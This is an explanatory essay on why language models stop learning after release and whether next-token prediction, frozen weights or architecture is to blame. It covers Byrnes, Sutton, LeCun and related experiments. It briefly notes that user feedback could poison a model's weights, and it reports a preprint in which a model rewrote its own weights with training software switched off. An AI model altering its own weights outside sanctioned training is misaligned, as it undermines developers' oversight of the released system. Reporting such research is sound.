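# Can next-token prediction support continual learning, or must it be replaced?

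## How language models learn, and why they stop at release

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the text that follows a given passage. Developers train it mainly on this task, called next-token prediction, using a substantial part of the internet. They then adjust its behaviour in shorter rounds of training before releasing it. The released model does not normally change again, so it lacks continual learning, which is lasting change during use that adds knowledge or skill without destroying what the model had already learned.

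Researchers disagree about why language models don't keep learning after release. Some think next-token prediction is the wrong training objective for a system that should learn while in use, and want to replace it. Others would leave the trained network unchanged and give it a better memory, or keep training it after release with more careful methods. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact understanding of what the training does.

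### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, and large models have many billions of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and notes that even a specialist would struggle to tell from such numbers what a model does.

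In training, the next token is already there in the text, so a program can check every forecast. For a text x₁, …, xₙ the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the sum, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing. As the probability falls towards 0 the cost grows without limit.

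Suppose a model has read "The cat sat" and the text continues "on the mat". The model gives probability 0.5 to "on", then 0.8 to "the", then 0.2 to "mat". Using natural logarithms, the losses at the three positions are about 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, or roughly 2.5 in total, mostly from "mat". Suppose the model gave the remaining probability at the last position to "sofa" (0.5) and "roof" (0.3). The slope of the loss is then −0.8 for the score of "mat", +0.5 for "sofa" and +0.3 for "roof". Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the score of "mat" and lowers the other two. A step of size 1 on the scores themselves would raise the probability of "mat" from 0.20 to about 0.46 and reduce its loss from 1.61 to 0.78. Real steps are much smaller and change the weights, from which the model computes the scores. An algorithm called backpropagation finds, for each weight, the direction in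 which a small change would lower the loss, and the step moves all the weights a little at once.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is about 2.3, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The measure is old but still used. In November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and proposed it as a gauge for pacing AI development.

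### From pretraining to release

The long first stage of training, on general text, is called pretraining. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists the stages that usually follow: often a "midtraining" stage that eases the change of material, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The last two are commonly called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good answers and applies the same next-token loss to them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored well.

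Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Praising an answer does not change the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, and a chatbot that appears to remember someone is reading notes from a separate database. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and will not retire it before 9 November 2027. By then its newest training data will be about seventeen months old. Newer information can reach Fable 5.2 only through its context window, the text it can read at once, which holds a million tokens.

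Developers stop training a model at release partly because further training works badly. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write that further training on new data has either too large or too small an effect, for reasons that nobody understands well. The common remedy has been to discard the network and train another from scratch on old and new data together, which may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. According to an article in Transformer, developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned to update it. As a reader objected under the article, this is an overstatement, because a developer can continue pretraining on new text with some of the old mixed in.

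The other reasons have to do with control. Transformer observes that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist and well-meaning ones could gradually undo its original training. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model, which is true only because the weights are frozen.

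### What counts as continual learning

On a definition now in use among safety researchers, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. That much is close to a yes-or-no matter. How effective a learner it is comes in degrees, and depends on three things:

- it undergoes such updates constantly;
- it gains useful new knowledge and abilities from them efficiently;
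- it does not catastrophically forget abilities it already had.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reserves "real" continual learning for something stricter, but the broader sense is the more useful one for comparing methods, because it does not settle in advance where the learning has to happen. A lasting change can live in any of these places:

- the weights, if someone goes on training them;
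- the context window, where material from earlier work can improve later answers (in-context learning) for as long as the session lasts or someone carries its contents over;
- a memory bank, a store outside the weights that holds text or neural activations and that the model can read from and write to across sessions;
- the program around the model, often called the scaffold, which decides for instance when to plan, when to act and when to check the result;
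- the tools the model can call, including scripts that it wrote on an earlier job and kept.

A coding assistant that keeps a file of notes on a company's software already does a little continual learning, even though its weights don't change. It is less clear whether such notes can ever amount to what an experienced employee knows.

There is also a formal definition, which starts from a complaint about the tests. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that the usual measures each pick out one behaviour, such as accuracy on old tasks, without establishing how much that behaviour matters. They propose a single objective instead. At each time step an agent acts, observes the response and collects a reward R, and the aim is to maximise

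r̄ = lim inf (n → ∞) E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n]

under a limit on computation per step. This is the expected average reward over an unlimited future; the "lim inf" deals with averages that never settle down, by taking the lowest level to which they keep returning. The limit on computation matters as much as the reward. With unlimited computation and memory, an agent could retrain its whole network from scratch after every observation, and forgetting would never arise. With a limit, it has to give some things up.

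On this account, forgetting does no harm if the forgotten thing never comes up again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and relearns it for a year-long project. The informal definition is stricter about forgetting, but the two definitions probably differ little for a model with millions of users, since nearly any ability will come up again for somebody.

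The formal objective averages performance over an infinite future, so no finite stretch of failure affects the score. An agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps and then recovers scores the same as one that never failed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters for deployed systems because the people who rely on them are affected by those failures.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

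Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. A network can have either problem without the other.

Dohare and colleagues designed a test to separate loss of plasticity from forgetting. They divided ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and each test covered only the pair just learned, so forgetting earlier pairs could not affect the score. The networks got up to 88% correct on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the standard way did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which is a simple kind of classifier. Networks kept learning when trained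 with continual backpropagation, the remedy that worked best, which resets a tiny share of little-used units at each step.

Those networks were small by present standards, and Dohare and colleagues say that a similar systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Sources disagree about how far the two problems carry over to these models. Transformer reports that catastrophic forgetting is no less inevitable in modern models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models are trained in several stages on very different material, and that if forgetting or loss of plasticity were severe, "these training pipelines simply would not work." That seems a good argument against the strongest form of the worry, but it is weaker evidence about deployment, because developers choose the material for each training stage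 and can test the result before moving on, while nobody selects what users bring to a deployed model. The essay claims only that scale and pretraining have reduced the problems substantially.

### How the subject became prominent

Continual learning was a specialist topic for decades. Much of the wider attention to it dates from June 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published an essay on why he did not expect human-level AI soon. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his production work, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they stayed at that level while his human editors kept improving.

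Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson in which each student makes one attempt, the teacher sends the student away at the first mistake, and the next student has to play after reading notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for this to work. Patel did see models improve within a session. After he had rewritten a paragraph or so, their suggestions for the next one became useful, but the improvement was lost by the end of the session. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

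The essay drew replies from people with quite different forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn at work, and that models fall short of people only in degree, because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the problem might be easier than it looks. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. The fixed knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.2, released that November, does not refute his prediction, because the cutoff describes the training data and a solution could lie outside the weights.

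### Four suspects

The problem Patel described could have at least four causes: the training objective, the source of the training data, the sharing of weights between tasks, and the decision to freeze the weights. Arguments about next-token prediction often blame these together, without distinguishing between them.

The next-token loss does not determine when training should stop. Kumar and colleagues treat a classifier that takes one gradient step on every new labelled example, forever, as a special case of their continual-learning problem, with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label as its reward. If the labels are next tokens, the classifier is a language model that never stops training. However, this special case assumes that what the system sees next does not depend on what it did. That is true of a model reading a fixed body of text, but not of an assistant whose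 answer changes what the user writes next, or an agent that has just deleted a file. The objection to the next-token objective is strongest in these interactive cases.

The source of the training data is a separate choice from the objective. Pretraining uses text that people wrote, but a developer could apply the same loss to a transcript of the model's own work, or to a paragraph that a user rewrote. Reinforcement learning usually changes both the objective and the source: the model learns to maximize a reward instead of the probability of a given text, and it learns from its own outputs (on-policy data) instead of examples from elsewhere (off-policy data). If a model trained this way forgets less than one trained on worked examples, we can't tell from that comparison alone which change was responsible.

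Shared weights also make continual learning difficult, because a gradient step that improves a model's French may alter weights it also uses for chess. Researchers saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, well before large language models existed. Loss of plasticity also occurs in networks that aren't trained on text. Besides their experiments with photographs, Dohare and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Even with the friction of the floor held constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. The ant was learning from reward and its own experience, which is roughly what critics of next-token prediction recommend. A better objective might still be useful, but this result gives no reason to expect it to preserve plasticity by itself.

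Developers choose to freeze a model's weights at release, and they can choose otherwise. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from customers' own work, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. In a preprint from the same month, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues call the separation between training and use "a limit of our tools". They let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, with training software switched off. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody had independently replicated the result by late November, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains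 did not accumulate across sessions.

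## The argument that a frozen imitator cannot learn as its models did

Steven Byrnes published an argument in March 2026 that also centres on freezing the weights. Suppose developers train a model to imitate something that learns, such as a person or a game-playing program, and then freeze the model's weights. Byrnes argues that the model can copy what the learner did at any stage it has seen, but can't carry on learning as the learner would have. He meant this as a narrow point and did not conclude that language models are unintelligent, or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

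The argument relies on Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge. A model that stores a user's deadline has gained information. Knowledge includes new concepts and new ways of approaching a problem, which later learning can build on. He thinks people who discuss language models mostly treat continual learning as a problem of losing information, so they propose longer context windows or better notes. In his view, no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert. He would rather start from the human brain, a 2013 network that learned to play Atari video games, and AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself. The two programs began with random weights and became very good without any expert play to copy.

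### How the Atari network improves

The Atari player is a deep Q network. In each position it estimates, for every possible move, how many points it will go on to collect if it makes that move. It improves these estimates by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next one, plus any points scored in between. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the loss for one step as

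ℓₜ = [(rₜ + qₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁)) − qₜ(aₜ)]²

where qₜ(aₜ) is the estimated value of the move just made, rₜ is the reward that followed, and qₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) is the estimated value of the next move. A deep Q network uses the best-rated next move here and counts later points slightly less. Gradient descent treats the sum in round brackets as a fixed target, which gives the update

qₜ(aₜ) ← qₜ(aₜ) + α [rₜ + qₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) − qₜ(aₜ)]

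with α a small step size.

Suppose that in Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, the network's estimate for a move to the left is 2.0 points. The move breaks a brick worth 1 point, and the estimate for the best next move is 1.5. The target is then 2.5 and the error 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 2.05. Next the network updates its estimate for the position one move earlier, which was 1.80. The move from that position scored no points, so the target is 2.05 and the estimate rises to 1.825. Without the first correction it would have risen only to 1.82.

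The second correction therefore depends on the first, and a third would depend on both. The network makes these corrections without being told the right move. It computes these values from its weights instead of storing them in a table, so each correction changes the weights and shifts the estimates for many other positions.

### What the frozen copy would have to do

Byrnes now imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on a record of the Atari network's play. The record runs from the first random moves through a million iterations of improvement, and the transformer learns to predict each next move. Its developers then freeze its weights, and it plays by always choosing the move it predicts is most likely.

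Copying the Atari network at one particular stage is relatively easy. Byrnes asks whether the transformer would also keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it played in ways that the Atari network had never demonstrated. He thinks it would not, even if all ten million moves fitted into its context window. Once its weights are frozen, the transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context. It would have to use these alone to reproduce the effect of millions of successive changes to another network's weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what those changes lead to is to make them.

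Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, since people at both stages have written plenty of text. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of study itself in a way that would carry over to years of study in a field missing from the training data.

Byrnes does not think imitation is impossible in principle. An ideal imitator would start by giving every possible computer program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, and then shift weight towards the programs that had predicted well. This method is called Solomonoff induction. The Atari network's learning procedure is itself a program, so the ideal imitator would eventually home in on it and keep improving as the network does. It would not need much data. Ortega and colleagues give a bound showing that,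 however long the sequence, such a predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true program from the start by at most that program's length in bits. However, no real computer can run this search over every possible program.

A transformer can represent far fewer functions, only those that some setting of its weights can compute in a forward pass (one run through the network to produce one token). With more training data, it converges on the function among these that is closest to the teacher, which may still be a poor match. A reader of the post argued that because a forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers in order, the number of successive learning steps it can fit is roughly proportional to its depth, however long the context is.

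A transformer can fit a few such steps into its layers, according to a view of in-context learning that Von Oswald and colleagues developed in 2022 and Byrnes accepts. For example, suppose a model predicts y as w times x, with w starting at 0, and the context contains two examples: x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size 0.1, sets w to 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1.0, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 3.0. The same prediction can be computed without w, by multiplying each old answer by its own input and the new input, adding the results, and scaling the sum by the step size: 0.1 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4) = 3.0. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, computes sums of this form, so it can imitate one weight update without changing any weights. A second step would bring w to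 1.5, closer to the true value of 2, but it takes another layer. Byrnes suggests that a few steps might be enough to match what people work out in a minute, though not what they learn over months.

### A sealed data centre and an unknown science

Dario Amodei has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Byrnes imagines sealing human geniuses in such a place for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in. Whoever opened it would find entire new sciences and schools of philosophy. Could many frozen language models produce the same if their context windows were long enough?

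Byrnes imagines putting a textbook on an entirely unfamiliar science into a model's context window. He is confident that the model could not criticise the science or build on it. In a later comment he described a version that developers could run. They would train a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. The concepts in such a book depend on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who does not know what it means to multiply matrices, and a sentence relating two unknown concepts explains neither. A student can learn the subject because her brain changes over weeks of study, so that a page she could not follow in the first week makes sense in the fifth, whereas the model's weights stay the same from page to page.

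Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes supports his prediction by observing that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data and that current models struggle most in private codebases full of interlocking details that appear nowhere on the internet. Both observations fit his account, but they also fit others. A company would want good pretraining data even if its models could pick up new concepts from context, because it would otherwise pay for them to reread the same material in every session.

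### Whether notes can replace new weights

The most developed reply to Byrnes is that a model does not have to do all its learning within one forward pass. It can write down what it has worked out and read it again later. Within a pass, each layer can use only the output of the layers below it, including their output for earlier tokens, so a conclusion reached in the last layers can't reach the first ones. Once the model writes the conclusion out as text, the next pass can start from it. Over 10,000 tokens, a model with 100 layers performs a million layers' worth of successive computation, but only one token passes from the last layer back to the first each time, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

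Byrnes answers that text the model has written helps it no more than a textbook would. If no book could explain eigenvectors to the model in a single pass, neither could its own notes. He accepts that a language model with enough notes could carry out any computation by rote, without understanding any of it, but he does not think this is a realistic way to reach new ideas.

The critic disputed the claim that no such text exists. He argued that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, notice when an explanation has not helped, and try another. The process might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. He also doubted that automating AI research would require concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because the relevant fields have already worked out so much. He conceded that present models are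 bad at this kind of learning, and by the end of the exchange he was somewhat less confident that the right kind of text would exist for a near-future model.

Byrnes seems to have shown why more context is not enough by itself. His stronger claim, that no text could be enough, is a prediction about what a model can take in during a forward pass. Much useful work may require more than following rules by rote but less than understanding a whole field, and the argument about layers does not settle how much of that work a model with good notes could do.

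Another reader asked why a system that records new facts, looks them up and uses them should not count as learning. Byrnes replied that a person from 30,000 BC, given a database of modern textbooks, could not design a laser sensor without first spending years coming to understand them. He had no view on whether to call the database system a continual learner. It is one under the broader definition used by safety researchers, though perhaps not a very effective one.

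### Fixed weights that do learn

The best theoretical case against Byrnes is older than his argument. Ortega and colleagues show that training on a prediction loss can itself produce a network that learns with fixed weights. In their scheme, a program picks a hidden task at random, generates a sequence from it, and trains the network to predict each next symbol, then does the same with another task, many times over. The network never finds out which task it is facing, so it can lower its loss only by inferring the task from the sequence so far. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the network's forecasts satisfy

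π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) P(xₜ | θ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for a possible task. In words, the forecast is an average of what each task would predict, weighted by how probable that task has become given the evidence. This is Bayesian inference. The weights contain the rule for updating, and the network's memory contains what it has learned from this particular sequence.

The simplest case is a coin with an unknown bias. After three heads in four tosses, an ideal predictor with no initial preference among biases gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and examined its memory. The states formed a grid much like the one theory predicts, with one point for each combination of heads and tails counts, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" led to the same point. Mikulik,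 Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that networks trained this way also behave like ideal Bayesian agents in further prediction tasks and simple gambling problems. The two have similar computational structures, in that one can approximately simulate the other.

Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with limited memory can pick up such a rule from one long stream of data, even if nobody designs the tasks. The network keeps returning to the same memory state, they say, and the stretches of data between returns act like separate tasks. Nobody then controls what the network learns to learn, which they list as an open safety problem.

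These results show that a system with frozen weights can learn, but they don't refute Byrnes, because they hold only under certain conditions. The network must be able to represent the process that generates the data, its memory must be large enough, and training must find the minimum, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They add that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises. In the worst case, the number of histories it must tell apart grows exponentially with their length. In the coin example, two counts summarise the whole history, but a summary of ten million moves by a deep Q network would have to hold everything that network had learned in its weights.

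Byrnes made nearly the same point when a reader suggested that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. He replied that Bayesian inference is limited to the hypotheses it has, and he thinks a new science is far outside those available to a transformer. He accepts that a network that can hold a billion numbers in memory could in principle imitate the weight changes of another network with a billion weights, but he does not believe that training would ever find such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it.

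The theory also gives prediction a smaller role once the system has to act. To train an agent by imitation, Ortega and colleagues let the learner choose its own actions and have an expert supply the right action in each situation it reaches. This requires an expert for every training task, which a fixed body of text does not provide. To train agents that explore as well as possible, they drop the prediction loss and train on reward instead.

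### An attempt to copy a learning process

One experiment appears to be a counterexample to Byrnes's claim. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved each complete history, from poor early play to good later play. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, using the next-token loss with actions in place of tokens. Because play improves over each history, the transformer has to account for that improvement to predict well. Its weights stayed fixed after training.

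In a set of tasks called Dark Room, an agent moves about a grid of 9 by 9 squares and looks for a goal it can't see. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal and starts again from the centre after 20 steps. A harder version hides a key and a door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. On new tasks, the frozen transformer began badly and improved through trial and error until it played almost perfectly. It needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had copied, although that algorithm did slightly better in the end. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. Near-perfect learning also required a context long enough to hold two to four episodes.

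The essay *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The tasks within each family differ in little besides where the goal is. The model can wander until its context contains an episode that ended in a reward, then go back to where that episode ended. A model following this rule would improve on the same schedule without learning any general method of reinforcement learning. The explanation also accounts for the failure of the model trained on experts, which never saw what to do after an episode without a reward because experts always reach the goal.

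In another experiment, the model's behavior is harder to dismiss as a fixed habit. Laskin and colleagues gave the model ten levers to choose from. The better rewards were under odd-numbered levers 95% of the time in training, and under even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. The model still found the good levers nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it had evidently learned to follow the rewards, which is a real learning rule. However, the rule is simple, and the test lasted only 100 trials, so a tally of each lever's rewards was enough.

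Byrnes does not accept the result as a counterexample. He has proposed a better test, which is to end the training histories well before the teacher has finished learning and see whether the student goes on to beat the best play it ever saw. Laskin and colleagues trained their teacher algorithms until they converged on the best policy, so the student's training data already included that policy. Until a student passes the harder test, algorithm distillation is good evidence that a frozen network can imitate a little learning in a small world, but almost no evidence that it can imitate months of learning in a large one.

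### Reinforcement learning before the freeze

One reader objected that the post ignored reinforcement learning, which developers use alongside imitation to train current language models. Byrnes conceded that he had moved rather loosely between several claims. He believes, without great confidence, that most of what language models can do comes from imitation. He is more confident that neither kind of training can teach a model to do a long stretch of learning later without changing its weights. Another commenter thought reinforcement learning might still help, because longer training tasks put more pressure on a model to learn during the task.

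The broader claim makes the argument less damaging to next-token prediction in particular. If a transformer has too few successive steps to imitate a long course of learning, it has too few whatever loss it was trained with. Several of Byrnes's critics made this point and suggested that the problem is the architecture rather than imitation. One proposed adding a memory that the network carries forward and revises at every step, though how to train such a network remains an open problem.

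### Keeping the prediction loss without the freeze

A critic who hopes to build safe AI by imitating people agreed that in-context learning in today's models is too weak. But he saw no reason why better algorithms, trained only to imitate, could not imitate people faithfully over longer periods, including the way they learn. Such a system might change its own weights while running, having learned how to do so during training.

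The two had already used AlphaZero to pin down their disagreement. They imagined a transformer trained on the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement up to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. Both said that the transformer, with its weights frozen, could not continue the improvement to 3500. The critic expected that a future imitation learner could, given a chess simulator and about as many practice games as AlphaZero would play. Byrnes doubted even that. He granted that if someone wrote down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, imitation could in principle find which member matched a given person, but he saw the search as the practical obstacle. He estimated that even ambitious searches over learning algorithms have covered spaces that about 100 bits can describe, far fewer than the code of a single learning algorithm contains.

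A third participant described a system that keeps both the transformer and the prediction loss. A language model writes a position in the board game Go as text, with an estimate of the value of each point. It then writes its 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each, 196 positions in all, and uses them to correct its first estimates. It trains on the corrected text with next-token loss, then moves on to another position. Nobody reported building this system. Byrnes said he did not particularly disagree with any of the proposal. His point had been only that something must change the weights as the system runs.

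The argument is a much stronger reason to stop freezing the weights than to stop predicting tokens. Byrnes's post explicitly excludes systems that keep training. By his standard, repeatedly training a language model on its own outputs is a genuine continual-learning algorithm, whether or not it works well. He is more sceptical of some other ways of changing the weights, such as Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document directly into a small set of weight changes. He also expects that a closed group of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader asked why not, he declined to argue the point and said that time would tell.

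## The case for replacing the objective with learning from experience or from world models

Byrnes objected mainly to the freeze. Richard Sutton, who developed many of the main methods of reinforcement learning, objects to both the freeze and the training before it. He wants systems to learn from the consequences of what they do. Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, wants them to predict abstract descriptions of the world's next state instead of the next token. The two proposals overlap, but they address different obstacles to continual learning.

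### No goal and no verdict

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns from examples of a situation and what a person did in it. It can therefore predict what someone would say, which Sutton distinguishes from predicting what will happen. When the model answers a user, its training doesn't define a right answer for that occasion, so nothing that happens afterwards can count as a correction. Patel suggested that imitation at least gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a starting belief must be about some truth and that the language-model setup contains none.

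Patel answered that next-token prediction already consists of predicting and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response, and that a model in use does not change when a user's reply is unexpected.

Only part of this argument concerns the objective. A released model does not learn from its prediction errors because its weights are frozen, but a developer could keep training it on users' replies with the same next-token loss. The lack of a goal is harder to fix, because even if a model predicted users' replies perfectly, the loss would not favor satisfying users over angering them.

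Reinforcement learning supplies that preference. In its usual form, an agent chooses its actions to maximise

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a language tutor can give a pupil the answer, which earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later. Or it can give a hint, which earns nothing until the pupil passes a test two steps later, for a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9 the hint is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the agent should give the hint. A model trained only on transcripts would do whatever tutors usually did.

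Language models already get some training from reward, and Patel pointed out that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because the consequences of a step in a proof can be computed, while an agent has to learn the consequences of an action in the world. He conceded that nothing in principle prevents a system from starting with human knowledge and then learning from experience. In practice, he said, researchers who start that way become attached to the human knowledge, and methods that scale with computation overtake theirs. He made the same argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". This argument may be a good reason to bet against starting from language models, but it is a generalisation about researchers and doesn't identify anything in the network that would block later learning.

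Sutton's agent has four parts. A policy chooses actions. A value function estimates how well things are going, using temporal-difference corrections like those of the Atari network. A perception component works out what situation the agent is in, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. Patel doubted that an agent could learn everything a new employee picks up about clients and colleagues from a single reward number. Sutton answered that the transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and that reward is a small though crucial part of it. He therefore doesn't object to prediction itself. Much of what his agent knows would come from predicting what happens next, including the effects of its own actions.

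### The era of experience

Sutton developed the programme with David Silver, the researcher behind AlphaZero. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents that learn from one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of short conversations. The agents would use computers, instruments and sensors as well as dialogue, and plan with a world model that they keep correcting.

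Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents according to the measured consequences of their actions. A human rater may now judge a cake recipe by reading it, whereas Silver and Sutton would ask the person who ate the cake. They argue that relying on a rater's judgement limits the agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a recipe that the rater undervalues. The reward could be exam results for a user learning Spanish, or a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user trying to get fitter. A separate network would choose and combine such signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's reports of satisfaction would correct that network over time.

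Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result shows that a system can use experience to go well beyond its human examples when a program can check every attempt. By Sutton's own distinction between mathematics and the empirical world, it is much weaker evidence about empirical subjects such as cake or carbon dioxide. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learners never progressed from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They expect agents that operate computers and observe real outcomes to do so.

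In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with Javed, a former student, Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to seek the same benefit by generating artificial data. He and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is wrong somewhere and needs correcting in use. One interviewer objected that several self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers have to notice each mismatch with the real road and fix the simulator themselves, whereas an agent that had learned its own simulator could correct it from experience. That seems right, though it also implies that simulation works where somebody will pay for the engineers.

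Learning from experience removes two of the four suspected obstacles to continual learning, the training objective and the source of the data. Accounts differ on whether it also removes a third, the freezing of the weights. Silver and Sutton let an agent adapt "by any means", including in-context learning, so an agent with frozen weights could qualify. Sutton was stricter when talking to Patel, saying that a continual learner would put into its weights what a language model has to keep in its context window. Neither version removes the fourth obstacle, the sharing of weights between tasks.

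### Predicting states instead of tokens

LeCun accepts prediction and objects to what language models predict. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network called an encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its representation. Another network then predicts the representation of what comes next. If x is the present observation, a the action taken and y the observation that follows, a typical loss is

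L = ‖g(f(x), a) − f̄(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. Here f is the encoder, g is the predictor, and f̄ is the encoder that produces the target, often a slowly changing copy of f. Versions trained on images or plain video leave out the action.

This arrangement lets the encoder ignore unpredictable details. A network that predicts every pixel of a street scene must predict how each leaf will move. A JEPA can represent the position of a passing car and omit the leaves without increasing its loss, because the target omits them too.

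The same freedom creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder gives every observation the same representation, c, and the predictor always outputs c, the loss is zero, the lowest it can be, but the network has learned nothing. This can happen because the network being trained in a JEPA also produces the target. Next-token prediction avoids this problem because the text fixes the target, so a model that ignores its context has a higher loss at almost every token.

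One remedy is to update f̄ only as a slow average of f, so that gradient descent cannot pull the target towards the prediction directly. The constant solution still exists, but training usually doesn't reach it. Another remedy adds a penalty when representations vary too little. For one number in the representation, the penalty could be max(0, 1 − s), where s is that number's standard deviation over a batch of observations. If four video frames get the values 1, 2, 4 and 5, s is about 1.6 and the penalty is zero. If the representation collapses and all four get 3, s is zero and the penalty is 1.

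*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a JEPA avoids collapse, its objective is equivalent to compressing a large table of how often each observation follows each combination of an earlier observation and an action. A longer representation can approximate the table more closely but needs more data. The paper also bounds how much pretraining errors can harm later planning. In its experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting raw inputs when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult.

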